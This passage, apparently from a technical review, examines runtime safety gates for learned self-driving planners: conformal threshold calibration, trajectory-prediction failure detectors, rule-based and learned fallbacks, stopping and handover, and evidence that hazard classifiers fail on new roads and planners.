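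These figures measure errors in predicting traffic, not crashes. In 1,000 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, a planner using the predictions had seven frontal or side collisions and twenty rear-end ones, nearly all when other vehicles had boxed it in. The simulated vehicles also followed only trajectories that the network treated as possible, so the simulation could not test what happens when a driver takes any other trajectory.

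Using the lowest score means that one odd example can set the threshold. Conformal calibration instead lets engineers choose what share of hazards they are willing to miss. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to a system that warns drivers. For a gate, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Collect hazardous actions that the classifier did not train on, say 39 of them, and choose a maximum miss rate $\varepsilon$, say 5%.
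2. Score all 39 and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the second-lowest score and reject every action that scores at least that much.

The guarantee requires the new hazardous action to be exchangeable with the 39 old ones, meaning that every order of the 40 is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any of the 40 ranks. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest two, which has probability 2/40, or 5%. In general, with $M$ hazardous examples, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $\varepsilon(M+1)$ rounded down. If $k$ is zero, the gate has to reject everything. Avoiding this requires at least 19 examples for a 5% limit and at least 999 for a 0.1% limit.

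Thirty-nine examples is far fewer than a conventional statistical test needs. With the bound that Luo and colleagues use for comparison, engineers need about 600 hazardous examples to show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold misses at most 5% of hazards, even if it misses none of them in the test. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it averages over the sets of examples that engineers might have collected. A threshold based on one particular set of 39 could easily miss 8% of hazards.

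The guarantee also covers hazards overall, not each kind of hazard. A gate that misses 5% overall could miss most collisions with motorcycles if these are rare. Engineers can calibrate the gate separately for each kind, but they may have little data for some. The invented audit table has only three separate events for oncoming vehicles at junctions, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee for that kind is one in four.

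Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each scene to avoid counting related frames. They tested the method on recordings from nuScenes and Lyft, with about 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. They counted an example as unsafe if another road user came too close, using a distance measure that gave more weight to road users directly ahead. The observed miss rates stayed within the theoretical limits, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. At ten decisions a second, even a 0.1% rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour.

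Conformal calibration doesn't improve the classifier. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score in a robot-grasping test with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised an alarm for at least 90% of the successful grasps. The method uses only unsafe examples, so it doesn't need the base rate, but engineers still need that rate to work out how many alarms will be true and whether the gate is worth using.

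Chen and colleagues also tried a conformal method. The measured miss rate was 1.07% for a target of 1% and 0.06% for a target of 0.04%. The margins required varied widely between the 17 typical trajectories. For one with few examples, the margin was so large that the trajectory would count as possible at almost any output. Guaranteeing the miss rate for rare manoeuvres therefore causes many false alarms.

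An alarm can also come too late to be useful. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) accounts for this in calibration by counting an unsafe flight as missed unless the alarm comes at least a set time before the failure. Across ten training sets of 50 unsafe simulated flights each, the miss rate on 500 test flights stayed below the chosen limit. For a car, the set time would be how long the fallback needs to work.

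A gate can also limit false alarms over a whole drive instead of in each frame. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robots, uses complete successful runs to calibrate a threshold that changes over time. If new runs are exchangeable with these, the chance of any false alarm during a successful run stays below the chosen limit, however strongly its frames are correlated. A new kind of road can break this assumption, as it can for the other conformal methods.

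### Gates based on predicted traffic and uncertainty

Some systems decide when to act without a classifier trained on hazardous actions. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) looks for cases where mispredicting another road user makes the car's plan more dangerous. If the system expected a neighbouring car to go straight, the detector should raise an alarm when that car turns into the self-driving car's lane, but not when it turns away, because the plan is still safe despite the wrong prediction.

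The detector draws $M$ possible futures for each road user and calculates how costly each would be for the car's plan, mainly from distances and times to collision. As the car drives, it compares the actual cost with these $M$ values. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as the value ranked $M-n$ from the bottom, where $n$ is a number that the engineers choose. Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as a cost in the top share $p$ of the predicted distribution, and prove these limits:

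$$\text{false alarms} \le \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad \text{misses} \le \sum_{i=n+1}^{M}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}$$

The two sums contain all the terms of one binomial distribution, so they add up to 1. With $p$ at 5%, 59 samples and $n$ at zero, the limit on false alarms is just under 5%, but the limit on misses is about 95%, which is almost no guarantee.

In practice the detector did much better. Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 short prediction periods from the nuPlan data set by eye and found harmful prediction errors in 3.5% of them. At its best setting, the detector gave false alarms in 8.4% of the harmless periods and missed 7.9% of the harmful ones. A simple time-to-collision rule gave false alarms in 17.3% and missed 13.7%. Even with harmful errors this common, only about 28% of the detector's alarms would be true. When the researchers set it to miss at most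 5% of harmful periods without using any labelled data, it missed 13.9%, because the errors the labeller judged harmful did not match the top 5% of predicted costs. The detector also can't respond until another road user starts to do something unexpected, so it can interrupt a bad plan but not reject it in advance.

Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, do check plans in advance. Their system predicts several possible movements for every nearby road user, using the car's own sensors along with information from roadside units and other vehicles. It then estimates the probability that the car could follow candidate $c$ without a collision:

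$$P_c = \prod_i \Big[(1-e_i) + e_i\sum_m w_{im}\,s_c(i,m)\Big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the probability that road user $i$ exists, $w_{im}$ is the probability of its movement $m$, and $s_c(i,m)$ is 1 if the candidate avoids that movement and 0 otherwise. For example, a pedestrian might exist with probability 0.9 and have a 20% chance of stepping into the car's path, while a van has a 5% chance of pulling out. The pedestrian's factor is 0.82, the van's is 0.95, and the estimated risk is about 22%. The system keeps the planner's choice if its risk is within a fixed budget. Otherwise, it picks the candidate within the budget that is most similar to the planner's choice.

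The budget in CoSel corresponds to an observed collision risk of about 20%. By the cost formula, acting only above that risk would imply that a crash is less than six times as bad as a needless fallback. However, this is the risk if the car follows the candidate to the end. The system checks again at every step, so it can still avoid much of that risk later. For a gate that checks repeatedly, $p$ in the cost formula should therefore include only the hazards that the gate could no longer avert if it waited for the next check.

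Li and colleagues need a generous risk budget because their predictions get worse with time. The average error of the best predicted movement was half a metre over the first two seconds and two metres at four seconds. Near a junction, the predicted movements cover so much of the road that avoiding all of them would rule out most candidates that move. The risk estimates were also too cautious, since test trajectories with a predicted risk of 0.35 collided only 24% of the time.

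On 85 closed-loop simulated routes, the planner alone had a driving score of 57.6. Checking its candidates with the car's own detections raised this to 62.9, and adding the roadside units raised it to 70.7. The first gain is more relevant to an ordinary car and suggests that such a check can help even when it has no more sensors than the planner.

A gate can also respond to uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained ten networks to estimate the long-term reward of each action at a simulated junction. Each network learned from a different random selection of experiences and had a fixed random component added to its output. Training cancels out the random components in familiar situations, so the networks' estimates are similar there but tend to differ in rare or new situations.

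For each action, the system divides the standard deviation of the ten estimates by their mean and rejects the action if the result is above 0.2. It carries out the remaining action with the highest average reward. If no action remains, it gives way, braking harder than usual. Hoel and colleagues chose 0.2 because 99% of the values for chosen actions in familiar tests were below 0.15. The rule prevented every collision in the 100 test drives that resembled the training. When other vehicles drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training, the rule prevented most collisions, and the car used its fallback more often.

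A threshold on disagreement does not replace one on hazard, because ten networks can agree on a wrong estimate, especially if their training data all lack the same kind of example. The measure also divides disagreement by an action's average reward, which causes problems when a collision has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 1. If the average is close to zero, a tiny disagreement can exceed the limit. If it is negative, the ratio is negative too, and the action passes the test however much the networks disagree. Engineers also cannot put a value of 0.2 into the cost formula without first measuring how often actions with that much disagreement lead to a crash.

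## What the vehicle does after a negative output

Shafaei and colleagues assume that a safe action is already known when the vehicle's network outputs "crash". The cost formula for the gate allows for failure by including the share $r$ of hazards that the fallback does not avert. In simulators and on real roads, $r$ varies widely with the situation, and no single action keeps it low everywhere.

After the gate rejects an action, the car can carry out another of the planner's candidates, follow a trajectory from a separate planner, brake or pull over, or hand control to a person. These options are listed roughly from least to most disruptive, so a design would normally try another candidate first. Each option takes time, so the gate has to reject the action early enough to allow for it.

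### Warning early enough

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary van, and the planner wants to hold that speed. The car needs 0.5 seconds to get from a warning to full braking, and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. With speed $v$, delay $t_d$ and braking $b$, the distance it needs is

$$D(v) = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 7.5 + 18.75 \approx 26 \text{ metres}.$$

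If the classifier outputs "crash" when the van is 20 metres away, it is correct, but the car still hits the van, at about 8.7 metres per second. Braking is worthwhile anyway because it removes two thirds of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. A test that only counts recognised hazards would record this crash as a success.

Building the timing into the definition of a hazard solves this. The gate should reject an action if one more cycle of it would leave no workable fallback. If the planner decides ten times a second, holding speed closes the gap to the van by 1.5 metres before the next decision, so the gate has to reject holding speed once the van is within about 28 metres.

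The label on an action depends on the fallback as well as the traffic. On ice that limits braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 52.5 metres to stop. Holding speed 40 metres from the van is safe on a dry road, but on the ice a car that can only brake could not avoid hitting the van. Engineers have to specify the delay, braking strength and road surface before they label the data, and relabel it if they change the fallback.

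If every accepted action leaves a workable fallback, the car should always have one. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for vehicles and robots under two conditions. The first is that the fallback ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. Simulating a fallback for three seconds without a collision does not establish this, because a collision could come in the fourth second. The second is that the vehicle's behaviour and the obstacles stay as the software models them, which would not hold if the car met an unexpected patch of ice.

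### Another of the planner's candidates

In the earlier grid of nine actions, the gate rejected holding speed, but the car could still brake in its lane or move left. Pini, Perone and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan*, built a planner that chooses among alternatives in this way and tested it on public roads. Their network, SafePathNet, predicts several trajectories for the car and for each nearby road user, with a probability for each trajectory. The software checks each of the car's trajectories for collisions with the most probable movement of every other road user. It then favours more probable trajectories and penalises predicted collisions, with larger penalties for those that would happen sooner.

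All the alternatives come from the learned planner, so they can improve with more training data. But the check ignores other road users' less likely movements. If a van will probably stay in its lane but has a 30% chance of pulling out, the software checks only the case where it stays. SafePathNet also has no threshold for rejecting every trajectory, so if they all lead to predicted collisions, it still carries out one of them, usually one with a later collision.

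### A trajectory from a second planner

A separate planner can supply a manoeuvre that the learned planner never proposed. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) combines such a planner with one trained on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A layer of rules checks that the car can physically follow the learned planner's trajectory, stays on the drivable surface, obeys traffic lights, stop signs and rights of way, and keeps clear of the predicted positions of other road users.

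If a check fails, conventional software generates trajectories along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. These go through the same checks, and the car follows the one that passes and is closest to the learned planner's proposal. A proposal that follows the vehicle ahead slightly too closely may therefore lead to a small correction instead of a stop. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) gives the example of a car that would stop too close to a red light if the rules did not enforce a minimum distance.

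In simulation, the rules and the fallback reduced collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Vitelli and colleagues count passing within 5 centimetres of a vehicle, obstacle or road boundary as a collision, so not all of these were actual crashes. Many of the planner's errors fell into a few recurring types, such as cutting corners and misjudging the size of large vehicles. Planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving drove much worse by themselves, but had very few collisions with the fallback on. Most of the safety in these tests therefore seems to have come from the rules rather than the planner's training.

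On the road, the fallback controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time, or nearly five minutes in every hour. A fallback used this often is part of normal operation, so it has to drive well. The road test covered a little over 150 miles with safety drivers on board. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, the car would average 0.7 collisions over that distance, so a collision-free drive would be weak evidence for or against the simulation.

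Vitelli and colleagues also describe gaps in the system's rules, which set no minimum distance from the lane boundary and did not fully allow for errors in predicting other road users. In one simulated case, the learned planner took the car close to the dividing line on a trajectory that passed every check. That position left the fallback enough room only if oncoming traffic behaved as predicted. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

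Pini and colleagues later compared SafePathNet with SafetyNet, using their own version of SafetyNet because they had no access to the original code. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| | Contacts | Close calls | Excessive braking | Much slower than the recorded driver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned planner alone | 71 | 116 | 45 | 85 |
| Learned planner with rule-based fallback | 42 | 75 | 284 | 737 |
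| SafePathNet | 44 | 87 | 69 | 133 |

Choosing another learned candidate prevented about as many contacts as the rule-based fallback, with far less braking and delay. Each system drove only about 580 miles, so the rates of 42 and 44 per 1,000 miles correspond to roughly 24 and 26 contacts, too few to show which system prevents more.

The rule-based fallback also did much worse here than in the original paper, where it reduced uncomfortable braking from 312.8 to 24.2 events and increased slow driving by only 30%. This is possibly because the original planner braked harshly by itself, so the fallback was an improvement, whereas the later planner was already smooth. The 95% reduction was achieved with one combination of planner, rules and simulator, and the same idea achieved only about 40% with another.

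Companies have since adopted similar arrangements for production cars. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, describes a general design with three parts: Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback each compute an answer by different methods, and the Guardian checks the Primary's answer. The system uses the Primary's answer if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's answer otherwise, so an error in one part alone does not produce a wrong result. If each part were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, the system would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Errors are unlikely to be that independent if the parts learn from the same data or use the same sensors.

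The software NVIDIA presented in January 2026 for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two complete driving systems in parallel, one learned end to end and one conventional. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described an evaluator that lets the learned system drive when confidence in its safety is high and otherwise switches to the conventional one. This is close to the 2018 diagram, with a second driving system as the fail-safe mode. A human driver still has to supervise the car.

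### Stopping and pulling over

If neither planner has an acceptable trajectory, the car can try to stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the intended end state a minimal risk condition. Its 2021 edition defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This condition is not safe in every location, because other vehicles can still hit a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. Moving to the shoulder reduces that risk but requires more driving, possibly with the faulty component that made the car stop. Kodiak AI, which develops driverless trucks, argues that a fallback should be a planned manoeuvre to a safe location rather than just "blindly applying the brakes or randomly pulling over".

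Pulling over can itself cause harm, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over may be sensible after a minor side collision, but this car should have stayed where it had stopped. The software chose the wrong response because it had misclassified the collision.

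Kim and colleagues tested how much it matters to have the right fallback manoeuvre available. In their simulation, a car drives at 10 metres per second on a three-lane road with one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice. The ice has a quarter of the friction of the rest of the road, and the software receives this information only when the car reaches the ice. The planner is designed to ignore obstacles, so avoiding them depends entirely on a safety filter, which is software that alters the planner's commands when they would be unsafe. The table shows how often four existing filters failed in 100 trials with each fixed fallback. A trial counts as a failure if the car collides or the filter finds no permissible command.

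| Filter | Brake | Change left | Change right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MPS | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| gatekeeper | 78% | 76% | 82% |
| Backup CBF | 62% | 34% | 35% |
| PCBF | 78% | 30% | 14% |

Even the best of these twelve combinations failed in 14% of trials. Braking did especially badly, though part of the reason may be that the simulated car brakes only with its rear wheels. A real car also has front brakes, which usually provide most of the stopping force.

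The proposed filter failed in none of the 100 trials. It has four policies to choose from: braking, changing left, changing right and continuing with the planner. At each step it simulates every policy for three seconds and calculates its smallest safety margin,

$$H_i = \min_{0 \leq \tau \leq 3} h\big(x_i(\tau)\big),$$

where $x_i(\tau)$ is the predicted state of the car after $\tau$ seconds under policy $i$, and $h$ is negative whenever that state breaks a constraint, for example by overlapping an obstacle. The filter drops any policy whose margin is not positive. From the rest, it picks the policy that leaves the car the widest range of permissible steering and throttle commands, and then changes the planner's command as little as possible within that range.

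Another version had the same four policies but picked whichever required the smallest immediate change to the planner's command, and it failed in 34% of trials. A small correction now can make a larger one impossible later, so a fallback that always stays close to the planner's choice may wait too long. An older method for choosing among several policies also had no failures, but it took almost half a second per step, compared with 6 milliseconds for the newer one. With no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the trials all used variations of one scene.

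Stopping can also put a vehicle in somebody else's way. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, a delivery robot meets fast-moving stretchers in a narrow hospital corridor. If it stops, it blocks them, and it is too slow to stay ahead of them. The new filter could also send the robot into a nearby room to wait. With this filter, the robot completed 86% of the trials, compared with 14% for the best method with a single fallback, which was to go back the way it had come.

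### Collisions that become stops

*AutoAgent0* (2026) measures the trade-off between avoiding collisions and completing a route, using a system from UCLA and three other American universities that adds rule checks and recovery manoeuvres to existing planners without retraining them. The checks use a score much like EPDMS:

$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot TTC_{\text{ped}} \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,LK}{12}$$

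The extra factor $TTC_{\text{ped}}$ is zero if the car fails the time-to-collision test because of a pedestrian. The system accepts a trajectory that scores at least 0.43. If two of the three terms in the fraction are zero, the score is at most 5/12, or 0.42, and the trajectory fails. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test only because of another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass. With the planner used in most of the tests, the system checks the road and lane rules only at the end of the trajectory, so it could accept a path that briefly crosses a pavement.

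If no candidate passes, a vision-language model uses the camera images to select one of fifteen manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing, going around an obstacle and making a three-point turn. The software generates versions of that manoeuvre and checks them against the same rules. If they all fail, it sends the model the reasons and requests another choice, with at most three requests in each recovery attempt.

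The researchers added these parts one at a time to a planner called SparseDriveV2 and tested them on Fail2Drive, a set of closed-loop simulated routes with unusual hazards.

| | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of objects | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

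Each row includes the parts in the rows above it. The second row is closest to the 2018 proposal, with a check on the action followed by a known safe response. This setup prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes than before, so many of the collisions must have turned into stops or delays. Better detection improved both results because it removed false obstacles and found missed ones. The recovery manoeuvres got more cars to the end of the route but almost tripled the collisions, since moving around an obstacle is riskier than staying still.

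Even with the full system, the car sometimes avoided a collision but got stuck, mostly where it had to pass an obstacle in a tight space. When the software picked a manoeuvre at random, the car had about four times as many collisions as with plain braking and completed slightly fewer routes.

The researchers also compared the full system with six other ways of intervening, on 160 of the routes. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

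| Added to the planner | Routes completed successfully | Driving score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Braking when a safe distance is violated (RSS) | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| Adjusting speed along the planned path | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Adjusting speed and steering | 56.3% | 62.7 |
| Slowing when the planner's scores are uncertain | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| Language model chooses whether to stop (AESOP) | 48.8% | 51.0 |
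| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 61.3% | 62.6 |
| AutoAgent0 | 83.8% | 80.7 |

All six alternatives completed fewer routes than the planner did without any monitor. In one example, the method that adjusts speed braked for a blockage and then waited until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 drove around the blockage.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the alternatives, though, because each could replace the planner's trajectory only with one that scored higher. When animals crossed the road in front of the car, for instance, RSS's braking trajectory scored lower than the planner's, so the car kept going. The AutoAgent0 paper also used its own adaptations of the alternatives and tested each route only once. The results are better evidence that an intervention can leave a car stranded than that RSS or any other method is bad in general.

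AutoAgent0 is still too slow for real traffic. Its language model took a median of 4.2 seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre, during which a car at 15 metres per second would travel 63 metres. The simulator paused while the model ran, so the car did not move during the delay. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results do not show protection during such a delay, and that a real vehicle would need a separate, faster safety system. A language model could still be useful once the car has stopped, when a four-second wait is acceptable.

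A simple fallback can also fail after a timely alarm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* analyzes 30 simulated trips that failed despite the monitor. The planner was deliberately given faults on these trips, such as commands to skip a required checkpoint. The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, had started in all 30. In 24 the vehicle also violated a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle, and 21 took place in dense traffic. In nine trips the monitor detected the fault late or not at all, so poor detection explains some failures, but in most cases the fallback was not capable enough.

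This monitor reacted too late at the shortest prediction horizons. When it predicted one step ahead, it detected 97% of the trips that were about to become impossible to complete, but only 52% of trips succeeded. When it predicted four steps ahead, it detected 86%, but 72% of trips succeeded and it used the fallback about a third as often.

### When every candidate fails

The gate's rule must specify what the car does after a rejection, because the car has to act within the next tenth of a second. Two existing systems respond in ways that do not guarantee safety. When AutoAgent0 finds no acceptable manoeuvre, it brakes without checking whether braking is safe. Kim and colleagues' filter applies the policy with the largest margin, even if that margin is negative.

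Automatic braking can be wrong, as in the earlier example where the gate rejected all nine actions, including braking. A fallback that brakes would then carry out something the gate had just rejected. At this point, the limit on $p$ no longer helps. The car should compare the expected harm of its remaining options,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_k p_k(a)\,C_k,$$

where $p_k$ and $C_k$ are the hazard probabilities and costs from the gate's formula, with a separate $p_k$ for each action. A 40% chance of a gentle bump from behind may be better than a 25% chance of hitting a cyclist. This requires the classifier to estimate severity as well as probability, and to be reasonably accurate in exactly the situations where it has the fewest examples.

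If there is no time for such a comparison, braking is still a reasonable default on many city streets because it reduces the energy of most impacts. Engineers can test that default for each road type, speed and surface, and keep the vehicle away from conditions where braking fails too often.

### Handing over to a person

Shafaei and colleagues also suggest handing control to a human driver. Under SAE J3016, a Level 3 system may rely on a person who is ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

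Hecker and colleagues used their failure predictor from 2018 to calculate how many failures would be avoided if the human driver took over in the scenes where their driving model was most likely to fail. They did this for different shares of human driving time and compared the results with asking for help at regular intervals and with asking whenever the model was uncertain. They measured failures against the human's own driving, so the human could never fail in this calculation. The calculation also assumes that the driver is already in control when the difficult scene begins. A person who needs five seconds to look up and take over travels 75 metres in that time at 15 metres per second, so a handover would come too late for a hazard 20 metres ahead.

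Driverless taxis have nobody on board to take over, but they can ask remote staff for advice. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 strained this system by turning off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask for confirmation first. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, so many cars asked for help at once that the staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

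Waiting for remote confirmation is cautious behaviour for a single car at a junction, but the power cut caused much of the fleet to request it. A company that plans its remote staff around the average number of requests will have too few people on a day when most of its cars need help.

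## Testing whether the classifier holds on new roads and with new planners

Shafaei and colleagues write that their system would "generalise well to other use cases". They seem to mean that engineers can reuse the method for another component, rather than that a trained classifier keeps working in unfamiliar situations. Elsewhere in the paper, they call their check for unusual inputs "highly generalisable" because it learns what is normal from whatever data it receives, and say their reinforcement-learning agent could suit other use cases with some extra tuning.

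The claim about reuse is modest and probably true. But each new use needs its own data and training, so the claim doesn't imply that one trained classifier will cope with unfamiliar roads. The same paper gives a reason to doubt that it would. Its first case is a vehicle trained in a country with well-behaved traffic, whose outputs can't be relied on when it drives in a country with chaotic traffic. A hazard classifier also learns from examples, so the same warning applies to it.

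### What has to carry over

A miss rate from a test will hold on the road only under these conditions:

- The hazards on the road are of the same kinds as those in training, in similar proportions.
- The features that marked danger in training still mark it.
- The planner proposes the kinds of action on which the classifier trained.
- The classifier does not fail in the same scenes as the planner.

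The proportions matter even if the classifier handles each kind of hazard exactly as well as before. If $w_k$ is the share of hazardous actions that are of kind $k$, and the gate misses a share $m_k$ of them, the overall miss rate is

$$m = \sum_k w_k\, m_k.$$

Suppose the gate misses 2% of departures from the road and 30% of collisions with cyclists. If 90% of the hazardous actions in the test are departures from the road and 10% are collisions with cyclists, the overall miss rate is 4.8%. In a city where those shares are 40% and 60%, it is 18.8%.

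A direct test would run a trained hazard classifier in a new city or with a new planner and count its missed hazards and false alarms. Nobody seems to have published one. The available evidence comes from planners, classifiers for other tasks, and networks that rank trajectories.

### Hazards that were not in the data

To see how planners respond to unusual hazards, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, edited hazards into real camera images from nuScenes and left the rest of each scene as it was. Their benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes, with 21 kinds of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface. They ran seven planners on both versions. Their main measure gives partial credit for keeping some distance from the hazard:

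$$\text{HCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-u_i)\,\min\!\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is 1 if the planned path enters the hazard region and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the path's smallest distance from that region, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance. The best planner, ST-P3, scored 21.03%. This score is an average of partial credits, but it is close to the share of cases in which ST-P3 stayed out of the hazard region, 21.89%. ST-P3 must therefore usually have kept nearly the full clearance when it stayed out. The weakest planner, DrivoR, entered the region in 92.13% of cases.

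These results concern planners, and they come from single planned trajectories. A planner whose trajectory ran into the hazard might still have stopped in a closed-loop test, once the hazard was closer. Based on these results, a gate would have to reject most proposals in such scenes, and its classifier may have had no more experience of these hazards than the planner.

One part of the study resembles a hazard classifier. A vision-language model looks for hazards in the scene and recommends a strategy, such as slowing down or stopping, as a reminder to a second model, which then chooses among five strategies. With the reminder, the second model chose an acceptable strategy in 70.71% of cases, up from 51.86%. The share of hazardous cases in which it was not cautious enough fell from 45.53% to 29.18%. However, the reminder relies on written definitions of the same 21 kinds of hazard that appear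 in the test, so the experiment does not show how well the reminder works for unlisted kinds. Neither measure includes false alarms on the unedited scenes.

### Cues that stop working

A classifier can also miss a familiar hazard if it has learned to recognise something that merely accompanied the hazard in training. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested planners for this problem on 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. On average, seven learned planners had a success rate 22.8% lower on the changed routes. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of them, so nearly all could be completed.

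Some of the changes were small. The table shows a score from 0 to 100 that combines the driving score and the success rate.

| Change to the scene | Planner | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cones removed from roadworks | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Main warning sign removed from roadworks | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| Main warning sign removed from roadworks | SimLingo | 76 | 56 |
| People walking along the lane | SimLingo | 99 | 20 |
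| Wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it | The four best planners | about 100 | 0 |

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so poor detection cannot explain its failure at the roadworks. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than the obstruction itself. It also swerved around a mailbox that was on the centre line but not in its way, probably because cones usually stand there. A hazard classifier that relied on the same cues would miss the roadworks without cones and give a false alarm at the mailbox.

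The four best planners' combined score fell on average by 7.2% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 33.6% when they had to steer around it, and by 53.6% when they needed an unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. At one such blockage, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in front but still planned to drive at full speed. A separate classifier might have helped there, because it would only have had to recognise that driving into a detected vehicle is dangerous, without working out what to do instead.

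In *AutoAgent0*, a run-time monitor that slows the car when the planner's scores are uncertain raised the driving score from 70.3 to 74.5 on familiar routes, but lowered it from 63.1 to 60.7 on changed routes. A monitor that brakes by a safe-distance rule raised the score to 73.5 on familiar routes and 65.5 on changed routes. Neither monitor is a hazard classifier, and the differences are small, but the results fit the idea that a monitor that relies on the planner's own scores is less useful in unfamiliar scenes.

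### The same kind of road in another country

The clearest evidence about classifiers comes from motorway driving. For the dissertation *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (Technical University of Munich, 2023), De Candido trained ten types of network to predict whether a vehicle was about to change lanes, in which direction and how soon. The networks received three seconds of data on the vehicle's movement and its distances to other vehicles. The data came from two data sets, highD from German motorways and NGSIM from American ones.

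Nearly all the networks trained on the German data scored over 95% on further German recordings, but they all scored below 35% on the American ones. Guessing among five equally common classes would give 20%. When networks trained on the American data were tested on the German data, accuracy fell by only 25% on average, but these networks were less accurate to begin with, possibly because the American data set was much smaller. The task was to predict lane changes, so a hazard classifier's accuracy could fall by more or less than this.

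Both data sets could fall within the same operational design domain, which is the description of where a system is meant to operate, such as daytime motorway driving with clear lane markings. Keeping a car within its domain therefore does not ensure that its classifier will work there.

De Candido distinguishes several ways in which data can change. With $x$ as the situation and $y$ as its label, they have different consequences for a hazard classifier:

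- In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. The German vehicles were faster and further apart, for example. More varied training data can help with this.
- In a prior shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. Left lane changes made up 5.9% of the German manoeuvres and 2.5% of the American ones. For a hazard classifier, this would be a change in the base rate, which Elkan's formula can correct.
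- In a concept shift, the relationship between situations and labels changes. A gap that is safe to enter in a city where drivers make room may be dangerous in one where they don't. The classifier then needs new labels.

De Candido used equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping from each data set, so a different mix of these manoeuvres cannot explain the fall to 35%.

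Retraining on the new country's data helped there but made the networks worse on the original data. De Candido reduced this loss by adding a penalty for changes in the network's internal features:

$$L = (1-\zeta)\,L_{\text{new}} + \zeta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Values of $\zeta$ near 0 favour the new country. With values near 1, the networks kept most of their accuracy on the German data and also improved on the American data, though less than with ordinary retraining. Engineers who adapt a hazard classifier to a new city therefore need to test it again in the old one.

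### Actions from a new planner

In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a learned scorer on unfamiliar actions. They trained the scorer in GTRS, the planner that chooses among 16,384 fixed trajectories, only on those trajectories, then had it choose among 100 trajectories per scene from a separate generator. On NAVSIM's difficult navhard scenes, its choices scored an EPDMS of 36.7, compared with 25.6 for a random choice from the generator and 39.7 when the scorer chose from its training trajectories.

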